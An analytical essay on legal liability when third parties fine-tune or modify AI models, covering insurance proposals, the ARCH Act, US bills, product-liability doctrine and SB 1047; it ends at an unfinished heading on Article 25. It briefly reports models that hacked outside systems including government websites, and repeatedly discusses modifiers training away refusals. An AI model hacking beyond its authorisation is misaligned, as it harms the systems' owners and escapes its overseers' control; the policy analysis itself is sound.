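- The companies that most underestimate the risks are likely to move fastest and end up leading the industry. Economists call this a winner's curse. A premium turns a distant and uncertain cost into a definite one that even an overconfident company has to pay now.
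- If insurance were optional, the riskiest developers would be the keenest to buy it, which would raise the price for everyone else.
- Insurers could act partly as regulators.

Trout spends most of the argument on the last of these. Insurers often do little to make their customers safer, because competitors can copy their research and customers can leave if inspections become annoying. Trout expects neither problem here. Insurers would have to pool their money to cover such large losses, so they would hardly compete, and developers could not go without insurance. Insurers would also have to study how a catastrophe might happen and inspect developers, because there would be too few accidents to calculate premiums from.

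The nuclear industry provides a precedent for insurers overseeing the safety of the companies they cover. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers reactor operators' liability, sends engineers to inspect plants. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the utilities, requires its members to join an industry body that runs its own inspections. When one utility ignored that body's warnings, the body reported them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

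An AI insurer could apply similar pressure to a developer before release. The insurer could not inspect the computers of everyone who later downloads the weights, so it would have to base the premium on what those people might do with the model.

### The ARCH Act, clause by clause

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a more detailed proposal, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. It is a model bill for state legislatures to adopt, and has no legal force until one does. Unlike Trout's paper, it deals directly with models that other people have modified.

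The Act would apply only to catastrophic harm, which means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and injuries count if they come from one event or build up over twelve months, even across several models from the same developer, so a hundred unrelated deaths in a year could qualify. The Act sets no dollar figure for infrastructure disruption, so courts would have to decide what counts as significant.

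The bill defines a "frontier AI developer" as a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the basic calculations of training) and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The figure is in square brackets so that each state can choose its own. The bill would declare developing, training and releasing such models an abnormally dangerous activity, settling a question that courts might otherwise take years to answer. The developer would be strictly liable, and could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or against its design.

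The Act would spread liability along the chain of development, meaning the developers whose work contributed to the abilities that caused the harm or to the way the model was deployed. The chain includes whoever made the base model, whoever did material fine-tuning or other capability enhancement, and whoever released the weights. The Act would exclude a contributor only if its role was so remote that no reasonable judge or jury could find it a proximate cause. A developer could therefore seldom get a case dismissed early just because someone else modified the model.

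The definition mentions distillation as well as fine-tuning. If a modifier trains a student model on a hosted teacher model's answers, the teacher's developer could be in the chain, even if it prohibited distillation and never published any weights.

The chain includes only frontier AI developers. Williams and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning usually costs less than 1% as much as the original training. If computing use is roughly proportional to cost, a modifier that fine-tunes a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would use fewer than 10²⁴, far below the threshold. Most modifiers would therefore fall outside the chain, however dangerous their changes. A laboratory that had trained its own frontier model and then fine-tuned someone else's would still be included.

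Developers in the chain would be jointly and severally liable to the victims. Each developer's share in contribution would depend on how far its work on the model's capabilities caused the harm, how far it contributed to the deployment, and how close its actions were to the harm in time and function.

Under the Act, a developer that releases weights would be strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any deployment of them, or from any model derived from them, if the harm occurs within five years of release. This clause matters most for modified models, but it is unclear how it fits with the rest of the Act. The general rule makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm, without a time limit or a foreseeability test. A court would probably apply the more specific clause to open weights, in which case the clause would limit developers' liability as well as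 impose it. But a victim injured in the sixth year could argue that the general rule still applied.

The Act would exempt everyone outside the chain from liability, including companies that deploy or host a model, companies that build it into products or agents, resellers, cloud providers, suppliers of data and tools, universities and end users. Exempt parties must be independent of the developer, so a laboratory could not avoid liability by releasing a model through a subsidiary it controls. The exemption depends on computing power and corporate control, not wealth, so a bank worth $500 billion that carelessly retrained an open-weight model would be as exempt as a startup.

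Exempt parties would remain liable under other laws, however, so a victim could still sue the careless bank for negligence. The Act therefore channels liability less completely than the nuclear treaties do.

The Act would void any contract that makes someone other than a frontier developer reimburse a frontier developer for liability under the Act. A developer could still promise to protect its customers. This ban seems to cover only contracts, so a developer that had paid the victims might still try to recover part of the money from a careless fine-tuner under state contribution law, although a court might decide that this would defeat the purpose of the exemption.

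The Act has no cap on damages and no insurance requirement. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering an injury, and terms of service could not require arbitration. The Act would apply to harm suffered by a state's residents and to any model that people can access from the state, so one large state could affect developers everywhere by adopting it.

### The two schemes applied to the earlier example

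In the earlier example, two small companies modified an open-weight model from a $100 billion developer, and a user then caused $2 billion of property damage with the modified model.

If $2 billion is enough for a Critical AI Occurrence under Trout's scheme, the developer and its insurer pay the full amount, and the fine-tuner and agent builder owe nothing. If lawmakers had set the threshold at $10 billion, the ordinary rules would apply, and the victims might collect as little as $55 million.

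The ARCH Act would cover the harm because the property damage exceeds $1 billion. The developer would owe the full $2 billion if its training run was large enough and the harm was reasonably foreseeable and occurred within five years of release. The victims could also sue the two modifiers for negligence, but they would have little reason to do so.

If the damage had been $900 million, the Act would not have applied, and a developer that had taken reasonable care would have owed nothing. A slightly larger accident could cost the developer more than $1 billion, so lawyers on both sides would have a strong reason to argue about the size of the loss.

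The two schemes differ more in a larger catastrophe. The table assumes that Trout's cap is $200 billion, that the developer and its insurers can pay everything up to the cap, and that a developer under the ARCH Act has no insurance. It leaves out the modifiers' $55 million, which is too small to affect the figures.

| Total harm | Trout's scheme pays | Victims go without | ARCH Act pays | Victims go without |
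|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2 billion | $0 | $2 billion | $0 |
| $150 billion | $150 billion | $0 | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| $300 billion | $200 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |

On these assumptions, victims receive more under the capped scheme than under the uncapped one, but only because the developer was able to buy an enormous amount of insurance. Without it, they would receive the same under both, since they could collect no more than the developer's $100 billion.

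### Arnold's recommendation on released weights

Arnold, then at the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation, raised the problem of released weights with senators in November 2023. Existing law may treat a criminal's alterations to a model as an intervening cause that frees the developer from liability. Victims could then sue only the criminal, who probably has little money and would not be deterred by a lawsuit. Arnold also warned that victims may first sue small companies near the end of the chain, even though these companies can often do less to prevent the harm.

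Arnold asked Congress to consider holding developers strictly liable for harm from the malicious use of stolen models and openly released weights, or creating a duty to keep weights secure. Arnold's examples of lax security included Meta's LLaMA model, whose weights leaked a week after the company announced it.

If developers were liable for misuse of stolen weights but not published ones, they could escape liability by publishing everything. Treating theft and publication together prevents this. Arnold acknowledged that open release is a major source of innovation, and suggested softening strict liability by protecting developers that apply for a safe harbor and meet its conditions, or by limiting the rule to the largest developers.

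Another recommendation would require the original developer to build safeguards that people cannot easily remove, even though someone else would do the removing. For harms involving AI in general, Arnold preferred joint and several liability, which would leave the companies to bargain over their shares. Developers would be less exclusively liable than under Trout's approach, because a careless modifier with money would still have to pay.

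### The push in Washington in autumn 2026

Developer liability gained support in Washington after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, including government websites. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Former White House AI adviser David Sacks also supports developer liability, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). On October 9, a new White House task force warned developers to report incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm.

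It is unclear how far this support extends to modified models. Bessent and Sacks presented existing liability law as an alternative to new rules, and that law may excuse a developer whose model someone else has altered. In March, the administration had taken nearly the opposite position on misuse. Under its policy framework, as The Fulcrum summarises it, developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. The two positions are compatible if Bessent meant only the behaviour of unmodified models. In that case, the administration would not support making the original developer pay for harm caused by a malicious modifier's version.

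#### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. The day before, Hawley told a Senate hearing that if a recklessly made product crashes a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

The bill divides responsibility more evenly than that remark implies. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes it as an amendment to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face both if it failed to set up reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. The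 US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. Roll Call describes the developer's test as reckless design, which would be harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable precautions.

News accounts do not describe a separate rule for modifiers. Under the terms 葉 reports, the original developer's liability would depend largely on what the modifier changed. If a fine-tuner only removed refusals from a model that could already hack, the original developer should have known about the ability, and the dispute would be over whether safeguards that a stranger could remove were reasonable. If the fine-tuner taught the model to hack, the original developer could more easily deny knowledge. The fine-tuner might also count as the developer of the altered agent. Either way, the bill is a fault-based rule for one kind of harm and falls well short of channeling.

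Accounts of the bill's status in early October conflict. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it, but a day later LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they had announced plans to do so. The bill's prospects are doubtful because most of the other Republicans at the hearing emphasised competition with China.

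Hawley has not always supported holding developers liable for other companies' modifications. Under the AI LEAD Act, a product-liability bill he backed in 2025, companies that deploy a model could be liable for modifying it without authorisation, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Deployers could ask a court to dismiss the claim against them if the developer was available and able to pay.

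#### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, on October 7, and it is closer to strict liability. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

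Its effect on modified models would depend on who counts as the developer of an agent. If that means whoever trained the base model, the original developer could owe damages for an agent built by a stranger. If it means whoever assembled the agent, the agent builder would be liable, and in the earlier example it had only $50 million. News accounts do not make clear which meaning applies. Trahan's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, calls the text a discussion draft, which members of Congress circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill.

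### Whether the developer would be paying for someone else's wrong

Supporters of holding the original developer liable argue that strict liability does not depend on blame. A careful company could therefore have to pay if a stranger retrained its model and used it to attack a hospital, though many people would think this unfair. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI development with blasting and keeping a tiger, activities that remain dangerous even when people are careful.

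The comparison with blasting works well for harm that a developer's own model causes on the developer's own computers. It works less well once someone else has modified the model, because a blaster sets off its own explosives. An open-weight release is more like a quarry leaving dynamite by the road for anyone to use. If somebody blows up a bridge with it, the bomber is more to blame, but few people would think the quarry was being made to pay for something unrelated to its own conduct.

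Trout also relies on a test from the legal theorist George Fletcher, under which strict liability is fair when one party exposes another to far more risk than it receives in return. The patients in the hospital do nothing to endanger the AI developer, so the developer should bear the loss rather than the patients. This is a good reason to compensate the patients, but it does not explain why a careless fine-tuner should escape liability, since the fine-tuner exposed them to the same kind of risk.

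A right of contribution against the modifier, like the one a tanker owner has after an oil spill, addresses most of the fairness objection. Trout's proposal for exclusive liability seems to rule this out. The ARCH Act guarantees contribution only between frontier developers and leaves claims against smaller modifiers to ordinary state law. Of these proposals, Arnold's joint and several liability best addresses the objection, although the developer would still bear the loss whenever the modifier had no money.

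The objection is strongest when the modifier supplied the dangerous ability. A developer that trained a model on detailed virology, added refusals that were easy to remove and published the weights has contributed a great deal to any harm that follows when someone removes the refusals. A developer whose model knew little virology until a modifier trained it on a private laboratory's data has contributed much less. Trout's scheme would treat the two developers alike. The ARCH Act would excuse the second developer only if the harm was not reasonably foreseeable, and a court could easily find that it was, because anyone who publishes weights knows that others will train them further.

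## The case for dividing liability by what each party did

People who want to divide liability argue that each party should pay for the harm its own choices caused, because no one else could have chosen differently. A fine-tuner chooses the training data. An agent builder decides which tools and passwords an agent gets and whether a person has to approve its actions. The original developer makes none of these choices and, once it has published the weights, usually doesn't hear about them.

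The argument is also about incentives. Say a builder sells hospitals an AI agent that maintains their computers and can delete files without approval. There is a 1% chance that the agent destroys records worth $20 million, and an approval step costing $50,000 would halve that chance. The step would cut the expected harm by $100,000, twice its cost, so the builder would add it if it had to pay for lost records. If the original developer had to pay instead, adding the step would save the builder nothing, and the developer can't insist on it if it doesn't know the builder exists.

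Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, took the position furthest in 2024, when he argued that liability should arise only from applications designed for particular customers' needs, never from the base models underneath them. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Ramakrishnan is otherwise sympathetic to developers but calls a complete exemption indefensible.

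The argument from control doesn't support a complete exemption for the developer. The developer controls what the base model learns, how thoroughly it is tested and whether it is published, so a rule based on control would make the developer answer for those decisions. The modifier also doesn't control everything that happens afterwards. Williams and colleagues point out that modifiers often know little about how the base model was made, and that those who work through a developer's interface may be unable to repair a safeguard they have damaged. Each party sees only part of the risk, which is a reason to give both duties.

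### How American courts treat altered products

Courts have dealt with altered machines for decades. A manufacturer can often avoid liability by showing that someone else substantially changed its product after the sale and that the change caused the injury. Lawyers call this the substantial-alteration defense.

A leading New York case is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). Reed-Prentice made a plastic-moulding machine with a safety gate that kept workers' hands away from the moving parts. The factory that bought it cut a hole in the gate to suit its method of production, and a worker was badly injured when his hand went through the hole. New York's highest court overturned a jury verdict against Reed-Prentice. It reasoned that a manufacturer must sell a safe product but need not make its safety features impossible to get around. An AI developer could argue for the same ruling if someone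 else trained its model to stop refusing harmful requests.

Eighteen years later the same court narrowed the defense in *Liriano v. Hobart*. A grocery store had taken the guard off a Hobart meat grinder, and a 17-year-old employee lost his hand in it. Hobart knew that many customers removed the guards. The court held that a manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn against using its machine without the guard, even if the guard's removal defeated a claim that the design was defective.

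This narrower rule would help few victims of a modified AI model. Although a warning on the grinder might have reached the employee, one published with a model's weights would not reach a hospital that someone later used the model to attack, and the attacker would ignore it. The warning would mainly help well-meaning modifiers avoid weakening a safeguard by accident.

Many states also refuse the defense when the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen the change. This exception matters a lot for open weights, because publishing them invites people to change them. A developer could argue that it foresaw fine-tuning in general but not what this fine-tuner did, and the outcome would depend on how specific the court required foresight to be.

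#### Superseding cause

A superseding cause is a later act, usually by someone else, that a court treats as breaking the chain of proximate cause. A deliberate crime often counts, but under the American Law Institute's restatement of tort law, it does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's Supreme Court recognised that anyone holding anthrax has a duty to guard against a thief who might kill with it. On that reasoning, a developer that carelessly published a model able to help make a biological weapon could not avoid liability by blaming the terrorist who used it.

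Courts are more lenient towards suppliers of ordinary goods. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences, even though some will obviously drive badly. Most open-weight models probably fall between a car and a vial of anthrax, and courts have not said which they resemble more.

#### Component parts

Under the component-parts rule, a company that sells a sound part is not liable when another company builds it into a dangerous product. The two main exceptions are when the part itself was defective and when its seller took a substantial role in designing the finished product.

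In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), the family of a former sailor sued companies that made valves and pumps for his warship. He had died of a cancer caused by asbestos, but the asbestos came from parts and insulation that other companies supplied to go with the equipment. The California Supreme Court ruled for the valve and pump makers. One of its reasons was that manufacturers could hardly insure against unknown risks in every product someone might use with theirs. Ramakrishnan thinks this concern is arguably stronger for AI, because a general-purpose model has many more uses than a valve.

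The rule fits a base model well when an agent builder connects the model to a badly designed payment system, but poorly when a modifier only removes its refusals. Crane's valves contributed nothing to the asbestos dust, whereas a model that explains how to make a nerve agent learned the chemistry in the original developer's training, so the dangerous material was already in the part that developer supplied.

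#### Comparative fault

The doctrines above mostly let a defendant off completely or not at all. Comparative fault instead divides responsibility, because the jury gives each party a percentage. In the meat-grinder case, the jury split responsibility between the two companies, with 5% to Hobart and 95% to the store. A jury could similarly split responsibility between a developer that published a poorly tested model and a fine-tuner that trained it to hack.

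Who pays depends on the liability rule as well as the percentages. If each company owes only its own share, the victim loses whatever the poorer one can't pay, and the richer one may have too little reason to buy safeguards. Joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the full loss from either company, avoids both problems when the developer is rich. But the developer then pays most of a large loss even if its share was 5%. Supporters of dividing liability have to decide which of these results is worse.

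### Two bills on modified models

Two legislative texts would write the alteration defense into statute for AI. The first is the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise about the product. A developer would also be strictly liable for harm from a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous, including when someone misused it in a foreseeable way.

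The bill calls anyone who uses or operates an AI system a deployer. A deployer that makes a "substantial modification" takes on the same liability as a developer. The modification must be a deliberate change to the system's purpose, function, design or intended use that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated when the system left its control. A change that only reduces risk does not count.

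This protects the developer less than it might expect, because a substantial modification frees it from strict liability only if the modification was the sole cause of the harm. A retrained model still relies on the base model for language and reasoning, so victims could nearly always argue that the retraining was not the only cause. The developer could also still be liable for negligence, whereas Reed-Prentice avoided liability for both negligence and strict liability claims.

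Deployers that don't modify the model have more protection. A court must dismiss the case against them if they ask, provided that the developer is in the lawsuit, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay. If the developer is insolvent or out of reach, however, the deployer is liable in its place. An American company using a model from a foreign developer with no presence in the United States could therefore owe damages as if it had built the model. It could seek reimbursement from the developer, but if victims couldn't reach the developer, the deployer would probably struggle to as well. The U.S. Senate bill would require foreign developers to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits, which would help only if they complied.

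When the developer and deployer both contributed to the harm, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The wording is confusing, because joint and several liability and liability for a portion are normally alternatives. In the earlier example of $2 billion in harm, the victims would recover the full amount under joint and several liability, but about $1.5 billion less if each company owed only its own portion.

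The second text is the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. It makes the developer of a frontier model the manufacturer by default. If the developer proves that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm, that person becomes the manufacturer instead.

This bill keeps small modifiers liable, unlike the same organisation's ARCH Act, which exempts them. Distributors, including companies that fine-tune a model for resale, are jointly and severally liable with the developer if the model was defective and their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. The same rule applies to deployers, a term broad enough to include a hobbyist who makes a model available to others. Whoever pays the victim can recover from the others according to how much each contributed to the harm and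 the defect, how much each knew about the model's risks, and how closely its actions were connected to the harm. A modifier with money would therefore still have a reason to be careful.

### What is left of the defense for open weights

The Future of Life Institute bill excludes a long list of changes from its definition of substantial alteration, including routine fine-tuning, prompt engineering and other ordinary adjustments. The last and broadest exclusion covers any modification that the developer knew, or should have known, the release would enable.

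If a court asks only whether the developer could foresee that other people would fine-tune the weights or build agents on them, the defense will never protect developers of open-weight models, because they can always foresee this.

A court could ask more narrowly whether the developer could foresee the particular ability that the change produced. The defense would then survive in a few cases, such as when a modifier trained the model on a private laboratory's unpublished data or used a training method invented after its release. But courts usually require a defendant to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about, which supports the broader reading.

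Even on the narrower reading, the developer would find the defense hard to prove. It would need to show what the modifier changed, and probably to test the altered model against the original, but an anonymous modifier may have worked in private and deleted the files. The defense would be more useful for a hosted model, because the developer has records of any fine-tuning. If a customer sneaked harmful data past reasonable checks, that modification might also count as unforeseeable.

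A developer that lost the defense would not automatically lose the case. Victims would still have to show that the model was defective and caused the harm. In judging this, a court would consider whether the safeguards were reasonably robust against people training them away, and whether the developer had tested what the model could do without them. Developers would have to keep these records for six years, and a court could draw its own conclusions if they were missing. The bill therefore shifts the focus from what the modifier did to what the developer did before release. This is sensible when the modifier only uncovered an existing ability, but harder to justify when the modifier created the ability, because the developer loses its most direct defense.

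The AI LEAD Act has a milder form of the same problem. A licence that lets anyone modify a model arguably authorises almost every change, so almost no change would count as a substantial modification. A developer could forbid dangerous changes in its licence, but a court might still find that the developer had anticipated them. If the developer doesn't state an intended use, the court must infer one from the model's target market and how the developer distributed it. For weights that anyone can download, the inferred use might be nearly anything.

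As a result, the modifier may escape liability. The developer probably anticipated that a fine-tuner would remove the model's refusals, so that change may not be "substantial" and may not shift liability onto the fine-tuner. Victims would then have to rely on other parts of the bill, such as its rule on intentional misuse, or on state negligence law. Whether the developer foresaw a change is relevant to the developer's responsibility, but it's a poor reason to excuse the person who made the change.

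### The negligence view

Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on ordinary negligence, under which a developer is liable for harm others cause with its model only if it carelessly created or released the risk of that harm. In the article's main example, a developer gives a university a copy of its newest model. The university carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. The university may well be liable, but the developer should not be unless it had reason to suspect that the university would be careless.

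Strict liability would make the developer pay anyway, and Ramakrishnan expects developers to respond by refusing such arrangements, even those that do far more good than harm. Developers can guess most of the ways someone might misuse a narrow model, such as one that reads X-rays, but they can't do this for a general-purpose model, which also makes its risk hard to insure.

The deeper objection to strict liability is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their models. Suppose an open-weight model that finds software flaws helps attackers do $1 billion of damage and helps defenders prevent $3 billion. Under strict liability the developer could owe the $1 billion but would get nothing for the $3 billion, so it might decide not to release the model. A court applying negligence could weigh both figures and decide that the release was reasonable.

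Weil, the law professor who compares AI development with keeping a tiger, would use strict liability and have the government subsidise beneficial AI separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from blocking any particular ability that might lead to a lawsuit. This objection is convincing for a hosted chatbot, whose developer makes thousands of small decisions about what it will answer. It is less convincing for open weights, where the main decision is whether to publish, though someone would still have to estimate the benefits of each release to set the subsidy.

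The two also disagree about how far negligence reaches. Weil argues that courts look for a precaution the defendant failed to take, so a developer that took every precaution would escape liability even if releasing the model was a terrible idea. Ramakrishnan answers that the release itself can be careless, and cites a 2014 Pennsylvania case, *Lance v. Wyeth*, in which the court said that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. If courts accept the comparison, a developer could be negligent simply for publishing weights that it knows others can easily make dangerous. That would answer one of the best arguments for strict liability, but juries would have to judge whether the model should have been released at all.

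#### Harm too large for the developer to pay

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives developers better incentives when a catastrophe would cost more than they own. In one of the article's examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion in harm and has three safety programmes to choose from. The table adds the cost of each programme to the developer's expected liability, which cannot exceed its $5 billion. The last column assumes that courts would regard the $50 million programme as reasonable care and never make mistakes.

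| Safety spending | Chance of the harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Developer's expected cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer's cheapest choice is the $10 million programme. Under negligence it's the $50 million programme, because a careful developer owes nothing. So the argument works up to a point. The $200 million programme would be best for society, since it cuts the expected harm from $1 billion to $200 million. On these figures, negligence gives the developer too little incentive to adopt it, though Ramakrishnan says the incentive would be significant. Even if courts demanded that programme, the developer would do better to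 spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy.

The reasoning also applies to modifiers. A fine-tuner worth $5 million has very little to lose under strict liability, but under a negligence rule it could still decide to run a cheap test, because doing so would clear it of liability.

#### What victims would have to prove

The main practical weakness of negligence is that it is hard to prove, because the developer holds most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness when a model plainly malfunctions, for instance by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. This would help people hurt by an unmodified model. But when someone has retrained the model, the malfunction doesn't show who was careless. If a retrained agent breaks into a hospital's network, the developer or the fine-tuner may have been careless, or the fine-tuner may have intended the break-in.

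Ordinary negligence covers open releases that product liability might miss. Product liability generally applies to commercial sale or distribution, so it may not cover a developer that publishes weights with no commercial motive. Negligence applies to anyone who carelessly creates a risk of physical harm, even if nothing is sold.

Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence is the best foundation tort law offers for AI, but that tort law is not enough. Any kind of liability gives companies a reason not to look for dangers, because their own test results could become evidence against them and lead to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish serious wrongdoing. Yet society depends heavily on AI companies to discover these dangers. Ramakrishnan therefore calls for laws that would require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt and would empower independent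 outsiders to check their work. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal that such regulation might be premature and that lawmakers should build on tort law, but now considers regulation urgent because highly dangerous abilities are emerging.

The article rejects both strict liability and complete immunity for what others do with a model, but leaves open the important question of how much a developer should owe for carelessly enabling them. The university case is easy because the developer knew its partner and had no reason to suspect it. But a developer that publishes weights to millions of strangers can be certain that some are malicious.

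### A separate duty for fine-tuners

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, approaches the problem from the modifier's side. Zhang argues that the law treats fine-tuning as an ordinary way of using a model, when in fact it changes how the model behaves, what risks it poses and what it is suitable for. Responsibility should therefore follow this "capability reconfiguration". The proposal has five elements:

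- The ability to control the model is the basis for assigning responsibility.
- The fine-tuner has a duty of care that lasts through the whole process of fine-tuning and adjusts as it goes.
- Separate liability rules cover the data.
- An objective standard determines which new abilities the fine-tuner should have foreseen.
- The fine-tuner must disclose risks and keep records.

Zhang also identifies four kinds of risk that fine-tuning creates. New data can compound a bias in the base model. Training for one task can also improve a model at others, as when a model trained to find bugs in a company's own software gets better at attacking other people's. A model can be used in a setting it doesn't suit. Responsibility can become so fragmented that no one clearly bears it.

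The record-keeping requirement may be the most useful part of this proposal. A record of the data and tests would help a court separate the fine-tuner's contribution from the original developer's, and a careful fine-tuner could use it as a defense. The objective standard would also stop a company from escaping liability by never testing what it made.

The framework is less useful when a modifier only removes refusals, because the developer and modifier then shared control over the hazard from the start. Separate rules for fine-tuners would also fail to cover an agent builder that adds tools and permissions, even though the builder may have created most of the danger. Lawmakers would do better to apply the duty to anyone who makes a model more dangerous, whatever technique they use. Zhang thinks the EU's AI Act is moving toward this approach to fine-tuning through its rules on substantial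 modification.

### Whether there are too many modifiers

One objection is that no authority could supervise every modifier. Williams and colleagues describe modifiers as individuals, academics, start-ups and multinational corporations in many countries, and some of them are malicious. Their number has also grown quickly. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Rules written for a large company could drive a small one out of business, and a regulator that had to watch everyone would struggle to enforce them against either.

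This is a strong objection to licensing or inspecting every modifier, but a much weaker one to holding modifiers liable, because a court deals only with the few whose models have hurt someone. Williams and colleagues themselves see this as an advantage of tort law, which puts less of a burden on everyone else because it applies only to harm that has happened. They also found surprisingly few verified cases of a modified model causing concrete harm, although they suspect this is partly because the link is hard to prove.

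They consider three approaches. The first is to regulate modifiers directly, for example by making them register, test their models or report accidents. This lets a regulator act before anyone is hurt, but it brings back the problem of having too many modifiers to oversee.

The second option is to regulate the original developer and require it to limit what modifiers can do. Developers are far fewer than modifiers, so they are easier to supervise, and many that host models already monitor and restrict fine-tuning. But many of these measures would be impractical for open-weight models, where direct control over modifiers is most needed. Developers might also ban useful modifications to protect themselves, and a developer could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the rules prohibited it from doing.

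The third approach is to leave the rules as they are, clarify how tort law applies to modifiers, and publish voluntary guidance. It's cheap and quick, but victims may struggle to prove carelessness, courts develop the law slowly, and many modifiers would ignore the guidance.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now, placing duties on original developers when governments regulate them, and later placing a narrow set of duties on some modifiers if the evidence justifies it. The modifiers' duties would apply only to people who modify an already regulated model and who either knowingly weaken its safeguards significantly or have other reasons, such as a warning from the original developer, to think the change might create an unacceptable risk. These modifiers would have to register and show either that the risk had not become unacceptable or that they had dealt with it.

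Someone who removes safeguards to attack a hospital will not register. The rule would still let a regulator act against a dangerous modified model as soon as it found one, without waiting for a victim to sue. The guidance could also help define reasonable care for honest companies. A jury would find it easier to judge a fine-tuner that had skipped a published list of tests than one that had no list to follow.

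Some writers would leave more of the division of liability to contracts. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* suggests that AI systems could negotiate a separate agreement for each business customer, with the developer accepting more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. Such contracts could efficiently divide many losses between developers and modifiers that know each other. But people who download open weights don't negotiate with the developer. A reader of the essay also pointed out that a contract does little for injured people who never signed it. The essay concedes that the system would not suit catastrophes, and that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent them.

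Modifiers who cause harm should therefore not be excused just because there are too many modifiers to supervise them all. Dividing liability would probably make companies more careful if they have money to lose, but it would probably have little effect on anonymous hobbyists and criminals. People harmed by these hobbyists and criminals would usually recover money only if they could show that the original developer had been careless too.

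## Rules that shift responsibility once a modification is large enough

Under a threshold rule, the original developer is responsible for its model and for small changes that other people make to it, but anyone who changes the model enough becomes responsible in the developer's place. The rule works well in easy cases. A florist who adjusts a chatbot's tone should not have to test it for weapons risks, but a laboratory that retrains a model for months should. Deciding how to measure the change is hard. California's legislature and the European Commission both relied mainly on training compute, the number of calculations that go into training. The EU's new product liability law bases the test on the hazard instead.

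### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, usually known as SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. It would have applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

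This duty extended to "covered model derivatives", which included exact copies, copies modified without fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A modifier that used at least that much computing, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model.

The original developer would therefore have had to consider changes other people might make before releasing a model. Its tests had to assess the risks of "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include giving a model tools and removing its safeguards. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause critical harm. The shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, so the bill did not require anyone to recall published weights.

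The definition counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excluded a copy fine-tuned for $1,000 to remove the model's refusals. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the bill elsewhere required developers to plan for such changes.

SB 1047 relied on the state's attorney general for enforcement. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, the attorney general could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. The bill left other laws in place, so victims would still have had to bring their own claims under ordinary tort law.

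### Article 25 and the one-third guideline

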